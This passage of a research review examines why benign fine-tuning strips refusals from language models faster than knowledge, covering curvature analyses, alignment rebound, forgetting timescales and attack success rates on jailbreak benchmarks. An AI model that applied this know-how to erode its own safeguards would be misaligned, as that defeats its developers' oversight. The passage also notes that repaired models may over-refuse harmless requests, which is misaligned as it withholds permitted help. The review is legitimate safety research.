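Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each part of the network twice, once from 100 harmful requests with refusals and once from 100 SciQ questions with correct answers. They then calculated what share of the curvature in the 64 steepest directions came from the steepest one. In the baseline model, this share was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science knowledge. The gap was especially wide near the output, with shares of 0.718 and 0.223 in one of the last layers.

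Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions than science knowledge does. This doesn't by itself make refusals fragile, because an update might not move the model along those directions. The shares also don't measure how steep the directions are.

After benign training, last-layer safety curvature rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the equivalent SciQ measure. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign training disrupts how the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

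The loss of refusals could also have caused the rise in curvature. The researchers calculated gradients for fixed refusals, even after the model had mostly stopped giving them. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient for a refusal is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. A drop in p from 98% to 50% would raise this value from 0.0004 to 0.25, increasing measured curvature 625-fold just because refusals became less likely. The SciQ model still answered most questions correctly, which would keep its gradients small. This explanation doesn't account for the middle layers, where safety curvature fell. Measurements every few steps could show whether curvature rose before or after refusals declined.

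The two groups' findings about curvature are hard to combine, partly because their measures differ. In Ung and colleagues' experiment, performance fell more on tasks with a sharper minimum. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, safety training had reduced the curvature for refusals about 100-fold in most layers, but despite this low curvature, 25 steps of benign training undid much of the safety.

Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that favors flat regions of the loss. After training on 100 examples, attack success was lower with ASAM than with ordinary full fine-tuning, by 8 to 18 points in the Llama models and 31 to 54 points in the Qwen models. ASAM also preserved more of every model's MMLU score, so it may reduce damage in general rather than protect refusals specifically.

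A competing explanation is that some benign examples produce gradients that conflict with safety. To test this, the researchers used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With the first method, attack success in the three Llama models was 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, it was 62% to 71%, and Align-10k had a higher attack success rate than with random examples. Strong conflict is therefore not necessary for a large loss of safety. Selecting examples helped much more in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, where low-risk Dolly examples left attack success at 2.6%.

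### Does the refusal signal survive?

Guo and colleagues argue that benign training leaves the model's internal refusal signal in place but lets compliance override it. They applied the model's output layer to its internal state after each earlier layer, which gives a rough estimate of the most likely next token at that point. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance tokens rose earlier and reached a higher level.

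They then copied internal states between the aligned and fine-tuned models while both processed the same request. Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lost refusal–compliance margin. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model favor compliance.

This result is weak evidence that the change began in the final layer. The final state feeds directly into the output, so copying it would transfer almost the whole difference wherever in the network the change began. Copying states from earlier layers had smaller effects, which suggests that the difference builds up with depth.

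Starting the reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the fine-tuned Llama Align-256 model, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in Align-10k. Guo and colleagues argue that the phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the model must have kept that knowledge through fine-tuning. But Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in base models with no safety training. The much larger relative drop in attack success in Align-10k is better evidence that some of its extra training survived.

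Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after training on 5,000. Some of this recovery may be new learning, as with the ten refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The benchmarks did not include safe requests that look harmful, so the repaired models might refuse too many of these without the benchmarks detecting it.

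Safety retraining after the 5,000-example runs restored refusals but recovered little knowledge. MMLU rose only from 30.6% to 32.7% in the Llama Align-256 model and from 27.6% to 28.1% in Align-10k. The researchers did not try retraining the models on knowledge, so they did not test how easily it would come back.

Some results suggest that changes in earlier layers matter too. In the run where Zheng and colleagues undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, freezing the bottom three layers lowered attack success from 99.8% to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six lowered it to 1.15%. Freezing the bottom layers should have had little effect if only changes near the output mattered. Asif and Amiri also found that the refusal signal itself weakened as attack success rose. Neither experiment used ordinary benign fine-tuning, so the signal may survive better under the conditions Guo and colleagues studied.

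### Other studies that report both losses

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports a third comparison, with milder losses. Its researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or bar exam questions. They chose learning rates and batch sizes that balanced improvement on the new task with scores on older ones. The table gives averages over three seeds, and higher is better on every test.

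| Training data | Refusing harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) | Resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | MMLU | IFEval | Mathematics (MATH) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 60.1% |
| Chemistry | 75.1% | 18.0% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 65.9% |
| Tool use | 73.8% | 17.6% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| Bar exam | 65.2% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 50.4% | 52.9% | 45.4% |

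In all three runs, the refusal score fell more than the MMLU score and less than the IFEval score. After bar exam training, the refusal score fell by 16%, the mathematics score by 27% and the IFEval score by 31%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, fell by half from an already low level. Safety therefore declined faster than instruction-following on the jailbreak test but more slowly on the refusal test.

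The bar exam run used the same learning rate as Guo and colleagues' experiments and lasted about 190 steps, but MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. When Guo and colleagues trained the same released model on Alpaca, MMLU fell by 4.6 points in 25 steps. A high learning rate alone therefore doesn't explain their larger MMLU losses.

Studies often measure both safety and capability without reporting them separately. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of safety prompts as well as on mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, but focused on the average change. Supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions lowered a small Llama model's average on the other tests by 28.9 points, but we can't tell from that average how much of the drop was in safety and how much was in capability.

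Even fewer experiments measure both safety and capability at several points in training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored harmfulness and accuracy after each of five epochs, but they measured accuracy only on the task the model was learning. That accuracy rose in nearly every run, so it couldn't be used to measure how much the model was forgetting.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reports ARC accuracy every 50 steps but does not report refusals at the same intervals. *TRACE* (2023) defines separate measures of change in general ability, instruction-following and safety after each task in a sequence. These measures can track all three over time, but the effect of training length is hard to isolate because each measurement follows training on a different task.

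None of these studies measures both refusals and general capability at several points in a single run on one dataset. Guo and colleagues came closest, with separate runs on 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Even the shortest run lasted 25 steps, and by then the model had already lost much of its safety behavior.

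## Data volume and surface behavior as explanations of the gap

Refusals could decline before knowledge for reasons other than curvature. Models learn to refuse from far less data than they use to learn language and facts, so further training might undo refusal first. Training might also change a model's output quickly while leaving its internal representations in place for much longer, in which case a refusal test would show the change before a knowledge test did.

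### A theorem about dataset size

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. A token that the model gives a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training that lowers the loss on a dataset therefore reduces the number of bits needed to store it.

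Their theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for the pre-training data, D₂ is smaller and stands for the alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller set of new data. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. The normalized compression rates γ₁ and γ₂ describe how well the model encodes D₁ and D₂. When k is very large and l very small:

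dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

As the amount of new data grows, the compression rate for the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as the rate for the pre-training data. The symbol Θ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Suppose a model had 2,000 tokens of pre-training data for every token of alignment data (an invented ratio). If, after training on new data, encoding the pre-training text took 0.0001 more bits per token, encoding the alignment data would take about 0.2 more bits per token, ignoring the constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so if one is 2,000 times stiffer than the other, it stretches 1/2,000 as far.

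### Gaps in the derivation

The constant can matter more than the ratio. The proof assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve whose shape depends on a number α. According to the proof's derivatives, the alignment data's rate changes (k + α²)/(α² − 1) times as fast as the pre-training data's. With k at 2,000, that is 668 times as fast if α is 2, 21 times if α is 10, and less than twice as fast if α is 50. Ji and colleagues assume that α is large but don't measure it, and they name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. Their statement that the difference often spans several orders of magnitude therefore depends on α, whose value is unknown.

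The direction of the change is also unclear. The normalized rate is a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise should mean a shorter code and better predictions, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. The theorem may show that the smaller dataset is more sensitive to new data, but it doesn't establish that the new data do harm.

The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but real models go through pre-training, alignment and fine-tuning in that order. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment showed that the order of training, which makes no difference in the theorem, is central to forgetting, so the theorem is closer to an analogy than a prediction for a model that keeps training.

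### Training in the opposite direction

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained the base models Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The desired behavior was continuing film reviews in a positive tone in one task and giving safe replies to single questions in the other.

Models that had seen more examples of the desired behavior started with better scores, but their scores fell faster once the opposing training began and ended up worse than those of the other models. The decline eventually slowed and leveled off in all of them. Ji and colleagues call the initial fall "rebound". They argue that a heavily trained model starts far from its pre-trained behavior, returns toward it quickly, and changes little once it is close.

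A better starting score could explain why a model's score fell faster, but not why it ended up worse. If two models lose the same share of their advantage at every step, as in Loftus's example of radioactive decay, the one that starts ahead stays ahead. Here the model that started ahead finished behind, so the additional training seems to have made the behavior easier to undo.

This fits poorly with the theorem, because more alignment data means a smaller k and should make the alignment data less sensitive. One possible reason is that more training makes a model's answers more uniform, and greater uniformity sped up the loss of safety in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The pattern may also occur only when models are later trained on opposing data. When Guo and colleagues trained on benign instructions, models with about 10,000 extra safety examples stayed safer than models with 256.

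Larger models and more pre-training data both strengthened the rebound. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. Ji and colleagues also tested copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, and the copies with more pre-training fell faster. These runs come closest to testing the theorem because they vary the size of D₁, although the largest D₁ was only 1.5 times the smallest. Further runs on film reviews showed the same trend over a tenfold range, using copies saved after 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens.

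The effect also occurs with bad behavior. On film reviews, models that first learned a negative tone and then trained on positive examples rebounded too. The same thing happened when Ji and colleagues used DPO for the opposing stage. These results support the general account that a small, recent body of training is easy to reverse, whatever it teaches.

A separate experiment by Ji and colleagues tested whether models return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning more easily than they advance to a later one. They saved three copies of a model at equal intervals during one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B on safety data. The two directions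 also used different target answers, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

All the rebound runs used data that contradicted the trained behavior. Such data would probably change a model quickly even without any pull from pre-training. Ji and colleagues tracked only the behavior they had trained, so we can't tell from their runs whether knowledge and reasoning declined too. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models lose less of their ability to predict pre-training text. If both findings applied to aligned chat models, the gap between safety and capability should widen with model size, but neither group measured both losses in one model.

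Bach and colleagues describe rebound and Peng and colleagues' safety basin as complementary views of fragile alignment. With rebound, safety falls quickly and then levels off, whereas in the basin it holds steady until a sharp drop. Both can be right because Peng and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, which training on opposing data does not do.

### Safety learned during pre-training

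If refusals are fragile because they come from a small dataset, safety learned from a large share of the pre-training data should last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) test this with benign data in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a web-text collection, then gave them nearly the same instruction and safety training. Attack success was low for all the models at that point. They then fine-tuned each model on the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

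| Pre-training data | Attack success after GSM8K training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational texts about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags that mark unsafe passages | about 8% |

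During the mathematics training, attack success nearly quadrupled for the model trained on ordinary text but rose only slightly for the model with all the additions.

Both models ended up close to their attack success rates from before any instruction training, which were 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-trained one. A return to pre-trained behavior would produce this pattern, but the match may be partly a coincidence because the researchers had to test the base models with half-finished harmful texts instead of requests.

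The model trained only on the safest text became less safe than the model trained on ordinary text, even though nearly all of its pre-training data were harmless. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. The volume of harmless text therefore doesn't seem to protect refusals. If volume matters, it must be the volume of text that shows how to handle harmful material.

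The study also can't separate the effect of the amount of safety data from the effect of its timing. Attack success after training on GSM8K was about 30% when the researchers added the tags only during instruction training, compared with about 8% when they added them during pre-training. The pre-training version started earlier and also used far more tagged text. The tags can also be used to filter answers during generation, by discarding the continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Some of the final improvement may come from this filter rather than from safer weights.

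Maini and colleagues compared the models' general ability on nine benchmarks to check that the new pre-training data had not reduced it, but they did not use the benchmarks to track what the models lost during the GSM8K stage. The study supports the idea that safety lasts longer when a model learns it earlier and from more data, but it does not show whether that safety would last as long as knowledge.

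### Fast changes in output, slow changes inside

Even if safety and knowledge were equally durable inside a model, a refusal test could show a loss first. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model's internal representations last after its output has changed in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial language so that they would know exactly what the model had learned. Its grammar builds sequences of 16 tokens in four levels. At each level, a symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable pairs, just as a speaker can express one idea in different words. They trained transformers with 12.6 million weights on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansions.

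The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share of the output fell from about half to almost zero. For much longer, a deleted expansion in the input produced nearly the same internal state as a permitted one with the same meaning, and the models could still use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps than the change in output took.

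The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, which Luo and colleagues write as η. Their optimizer, Adam, makes each update to a weight roughly as large as η. If the updates all push a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the weight moves only about η√t. Solving for the number of steps gives:

steps needed under a steady push ≈ distance/η

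steps needed under random pushes ≈ (distance/η)²

Luo and colleagues attribute the change in output to the steady push and the change in representations to accumulated noise. If the output took 1,000 steps to change and the representations took 100,000, halving the learning rate would double the first number to 2,000 and quadruple the second to 400,000. The researchers measured both changes at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves lined up when they multiplied time by the learning rate for the output and by its square for the representations.

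Two more experiments support this explanation. The first changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The output stopped changing, but the representations declined on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause their decline. The second added a penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pre-trained values. A strong enough penalty preserved the representations throughout the run, but the deleted expansions disappeared from the output just as quickly, because changing the output required only a small movement of the weights.

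### From French sentences to refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pre-trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The share of French in its output dropped rapidly, well before step 100.

To test whether the model could still process French, the researchers compared its internal states for French sentences with its states for the same sentences with the words shuffled. If the two sets of states are nearly the same, the model no longer represents what the sentences mean. They became much more alike only after step 100. When the researchers resumed bilingual training before then, the model immediately started writing French again, even though it had stopped. Recovery was much slower when they waited longer.

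Training on French alone suppressed English in the same way, and a model trained on English and Turkish behaved similarly. Fine-tuning two larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on particular formatting styles produced a similar separation only in some cases. Luo and colleagues tested the learning-rate formulas only in the artificial grammar.

Applying this to refusal is an inference, since none of these models had learned to refuse anything. It fits the hidden knowledge in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment and the refusal signal that Guo and colleagues still found in models that had begun to comply. After Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 70.5% of AdvBench requests, but it still scored 0.89 on a measure of whether its replies showed that it recognized the request as harmful. This also hints that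 the model kept much of its ability to recognize harm after it had mostly stopped acting on it.

In Asif and Amiri's 1,000-step run, the model's internal refusal signal weakened before most of the rise in attack success. This is only weak evidence against two timescales, because that signal may be more closely tied to the model's output than to its understanding of harm.

A bigger difficulty is that every English sentence teaches the model not to write French in that position, whereas a dataset of ordinary instructions contains no harmful requests and so never directly teaches the model not to refuse one. The change has to spread from ordinary answers to refusals, perhaps through the opening tokens, as Qi and colleagues suggest.

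The learning-rate formulas also give a testable prediction. If refusals follow the fast timescale and knowledge the slow one, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should leave the loss of refusals unchanged, but the slow change should be only half as far along. One existing result fits this account poorly, because a ten-step warmup in Qi and colleagues' SAMSum runs prevented most of the damage to refusals instead of slightly delaying it.

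### Whether the loss of refusals is ordinary forgetting

Researchers use "forgetting" in different ways. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which studies models trained on reasoning tasks, measures forgetting as the change in the rate of unsafe behavior. By that definition, any loss of refusals after further training is forgetting. The substantive disagreement is over whether refusals fade through the same process as other learned behavior or through one specific to safety.

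Alssum and colleagues take the first view, which they tested by applying existing methods for reducing ordinary forgetting. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on one of three benign tasks. The table gives average attack success on three test sets.

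| Method | How it protects earlier learning | School mathematics | Sentiment of film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Repeats safety examples and matches the aligned model's original outputs on them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Keeps the model's final internal states on the new data close to the aligned model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
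| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | Penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher information for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The success of DER is weak evidence about the cause, because repeating safety examples amounts to more safety training, which would probably restore refusals however the model had lost them. LwF is more informative because it uses no safety examples during fine-tuning and contains nothing specific to refusal, yet it cut attack success on the mathematics task from 66.0% to 2.7%. Limiting how much the model's responses to ordinary mathematics problems could change was enough to protect most of its refusals, as one would expect if refusals were lost as a side effect of general change. The model also learned less of the new skill, with 20.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems compared with 24.8% under ordinary fine-tuning.

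EWC is one of the best-known remedies for forgetting, but it did little to preserve refusals during mathematics training. It preserved them better during code training, but the model's score on the new task fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. EWC measures curvature only once, at the start, and treats each weight separately, so it can miss sensitive directions that combine many weights. Its weak result on mathematics also resembles Luo and colleagues' finding that pulling the weights toward their original values did not slow the change in output. A remedy for forgetting can therefore fail even if the loss of refusals is ordinary forgetting.

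*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that these methods are still less common in safety research than in research on keeping old tasks. Alssum and colleagues also did not measure whether each method preserved other abilities from before fine-tuning to the same extent as safety, which would have been a more direct test of a shared cause.

Asif and Amiri argue that ordinary forgetting alone can't adequately explain the loss, and that fine-tuning displaces and destabilizes the internal structures that produce refusals. Their penalty experiment is good evidence that these structures matter, but forgetting any skill presumably involves changes to the structures behind it. To show that refusal is different, they would need to track the directions behind an ordinary skill in the same run and find that those changed less or in a different way.

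The main analysis behind their conclusion also used ten harmful examples, which train the model directly against refusing. When harmful examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, LwF stopped working and attack success rose to 55.6%. DER, which kept repeating the safety examples, held it to 3.5%. The two groups' conclusions are compatible if benign data cause something close to ordinary forgetting and harmful data also train the model not to refuse.

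Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions. Asif and Amiri describe catastrophic forgetting as a severe or nearly complete collapse of earlier capabilities. A model that could still do mathematics but no longer refused harmful requests would not fit that description, although many researchers would still say it had forgotten how to refuse.

Ordinary forgetting could also produce a gap between refusals and knowledge, because it doesn't affect everything equally. Models learn to refuse from relatively little data, their refusals depend heavily on a few opening tokens, and most benign training gives them no practice at refusing. Other behaviors that share some of these features but have little to do with safety have also declined sharply. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models got much worse at recognizing off-topic requests, and Qwen3-8B got much worse at following instructions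 after training on company documents.

A direct test would compare refusal with a behavior of this kind, such as replying in the user's language. Researchers could teach both to one base model, using equal amounts of data and equally short openings, then fine-tune it on benign text that involves neither behavior. If refusal still declined much faster, ordinary forgetting would not fully explain the difference.

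## Training conditions that widen or close the gap

If models lose refusals through ordinary forgetting, training settings that reduce forgetting should protect refusals too. Researchers disagree about how much settings matter. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of safety as inevitable when models are fine-tuned for new capabilities. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss to poor optimization choices. Settings can change the loss of safety several-fold. But most studies that vary them measure capability only on the new task, so they can't show whether refusals still decline faster than general capability.

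### Learning rate and batch size

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, starting from a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two processors. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it acts like a larger batch. Because gentler settings slow learning, they gave those runs more epochs. They measured capability mainly with MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that a judge model grades from 1 to 10.

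After training on Dolly with the default settings, the model had an attack success rate of 16.0% on the 520 AdvBench requests. The best settings cut this to 4.6% and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the best settings cut attack success from 18.5% to 8.1% but slightly lowered the MT-Bench score.

These rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. GPT-4o's grades, on a scale where 1 is safest, show a smaller improvement. On Dolly, the average grade fell from 1.59 to 1.34. This cut the excess above 1 by 43%, while the phrase-based rate fell by 71%. The best settings also came from a search over many runs, so some of the improvement may be luck.

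Studies have found conflicting effects of longer training, as Fraser and colleagues point out, and the learning rate may help explain why. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attack success stayed high at a rate of 0.00005 regardless of the number of epochs. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with further epochs while the MT-Bench score held steady, so the drop doesn't look like a general loss of ability.

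*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that harmfulness increased with the learning rate, then leveled off above 0.00005. Harmfulness peaked at batches of 10 to 20 examples rather than at the smallest size. The study used benign examples selected for the damage they cause, so ordinary data may behave differently.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models and more tests. The table gives results after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak contains jailbreak prompts and harmless ones, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

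| Model | Settings | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Default | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Best | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Default | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Best | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 42.6% |
| Phi-3-3B | Default | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 37.3% |
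| Phi-3-3B | Best | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 40.6% |

The better settings helped much less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. All three models answered fewer harmless prompts, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution toward every request. TruthfulQA scores were higher with the better settings, which suggests these settings protect more than refusals. The comparison lacks scores from before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether safety or factual accuracy benefited more.

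The dataset mattered even at the default settings, so optimization can't explain everything. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed explanations as answers, left attack success at 0%, and 50,000 examples left it at 0.2%. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembles safety data more closely than Dolly and Alpaca do, but the similarity was so low (0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1) that they doubt it accounts for the result. ORCA-style data can still reduce refusals, as Kalajdzievski found after training on OpenOrca.

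In one experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to an aligned model's weights instead of training it further, so training settings could not affect the comparison. Safety collapsed at a noise level where the MT-Bench score was still falling slowly. This is evidence that safety is more fragile than general capability. But they scored each refusal as pass or fail and graded MT-Bench answers on a scale, which may exaggerate the difference. The same may be true of Peng and colleagues' safety basin.

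### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues' own remedy keeps a running average of the weights during training:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η at 0.25, attack success after training on Dolly was 2.7%, and the MT-Bench score was 4.33, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Raising η to 0.4 reduced attack success to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. The averaged Llama model scored 49.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 32.6% after default training.

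Kim and colleagues argue that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model, but the formula as printed gives the original weights very little influence. With η at 0.25, their share after ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the average is almost identical to the latest weights. The improvement must therefore come from something the formula doesn't include. Mixing the original weights directly into the finished model is easier to interpret. It lowered attack success in Kim and colleagues' tests, and in CapTrack it reduced losses almost uniformly across abilities, which would leave the ratio between them about the same.

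### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA usually does less damage than full fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, attack success on AdvBench was 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning, and the TruthfulQA score was about ten points higher with LoRA. Some of this advantage may arise only because LoRA changes the model more slowly, since Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs did much more damage with 5,000 examples than with 100.

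Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the LoRA settings. The added matrices had a rank (the number of columns in the first thin matrix) of 16 or 64, and were attached either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all the linear layers. The learning rate was 0.0002 and the batch size was usually 16. For each model and dataset, they compared checkpoints across the four settings and five epochs and selected the one with the highest accuracy on the new task. The table gives the share of 1,840 unsafe requests that received a harmful reply, according to the automatic judge Llama Guard.

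| Model | Before | After GSM8K | After science questions with reasoning | After BoolQ | After ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on the new task rose in all 16 cases, by as much as 54 points, while safety often changed little. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, harmfulness changed by less than 3 points in every case except Qwen on ARC. The ARC and BoolQ figures are the least reliable because the judge often misread these models' one-word replies.

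Training until the model reaches a goal on the new task can therefore leave it about as safe as it was at the start. The study can't show whether safety declines more at a higher rank, because it averages the curves over all four settings instead of comparing them. It also doesn't measure forgetting on other tasks. Kalajdzievski found that training more LoRA weights increased forgetting, but did not compare refusals at different ranks.

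Training with LoRA does not guarantee that a model stays safe. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of only 8, and their model still answered most harmful requests after mathematics training. They had aligned the model themselves, so its alignment may have been weaker than a commercial chat model's.

### The training objective

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA with rank 16, learning rate 0.00002 and batch size 2, giving each run a fixed budget of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They then tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. The next table gives attack success averaged over the jailbreaks and token budgets.

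| Objective | How it works | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproduces the given answers | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | Favors better answers over worse ones | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Combines supervised training with a preference for better answers | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
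| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a safety marker to each prompt | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes distance from the original model | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that models trained with each of the six objectives were about equally safe up to 50,000 tokens and then diverged. On mathematics, they found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO became vulnerable fastest, while ORPO and KL regularization slowed the increase in vulnerability.

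The averages only partly support this account. Supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest attack success on mathematics, and KL regularization has the highest. On the other three subjects, the objectives differ by less than two points, well within the margins of error. The graph that best illustrates the divergence covers a single jailbreak, so the other four jailbreaks may follow a different pattern.

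The KL result is weak evidence against keeping the trained model close to the original, because the penalty's weight was only 0.001. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward moving away from the original. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe replies among the worse answers for both ORPO and DPO, which gave these models some safety training that the supervised model lacked. But DPO showed no clear benefit from the same kind of signal, so the data can't be the whole explanation. In CapTrack's tests, preference optimization also did less damage than supervised fine-tuning.

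Models that stay safer can also learn less. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had a slightly lower attack success rate than the inoculation model (8.7% versus 9.3%) but solved far fewer of the mathematics problems (60.0% versus 73.5%).

Those mathematics scores measure the new skill, not forgetting. The closest thing to a test of forgetting is a set of benchmarks for truthfulness, emotional understanding, toxicity and gender bias, and most objectives changed those scores little. Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic statements. Agreement rose in supervised, DPO and inoculation runs at 400,000 tokens or more, but not with ORPO or KL regularization. Some default behaviors can therefore change while scores on other tests stay about the same.

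### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested models trained this way on mathematics and code. Their reasoning improved, and they stayed as safe as before or became safer on five sets of adversarial prompts. The paper also proves limits on how far safety can drift when training penalizes KL divergence from the original model. It cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning weakened safeguards, so the method doesn't protect refusals under all conditions.

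Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison for general capability. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings each for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task, so that neither would look safe merely because it had learned less. Reinforcement learning left the average score on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, even without an explicit KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially, and the loss was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline on the older benchmarks.

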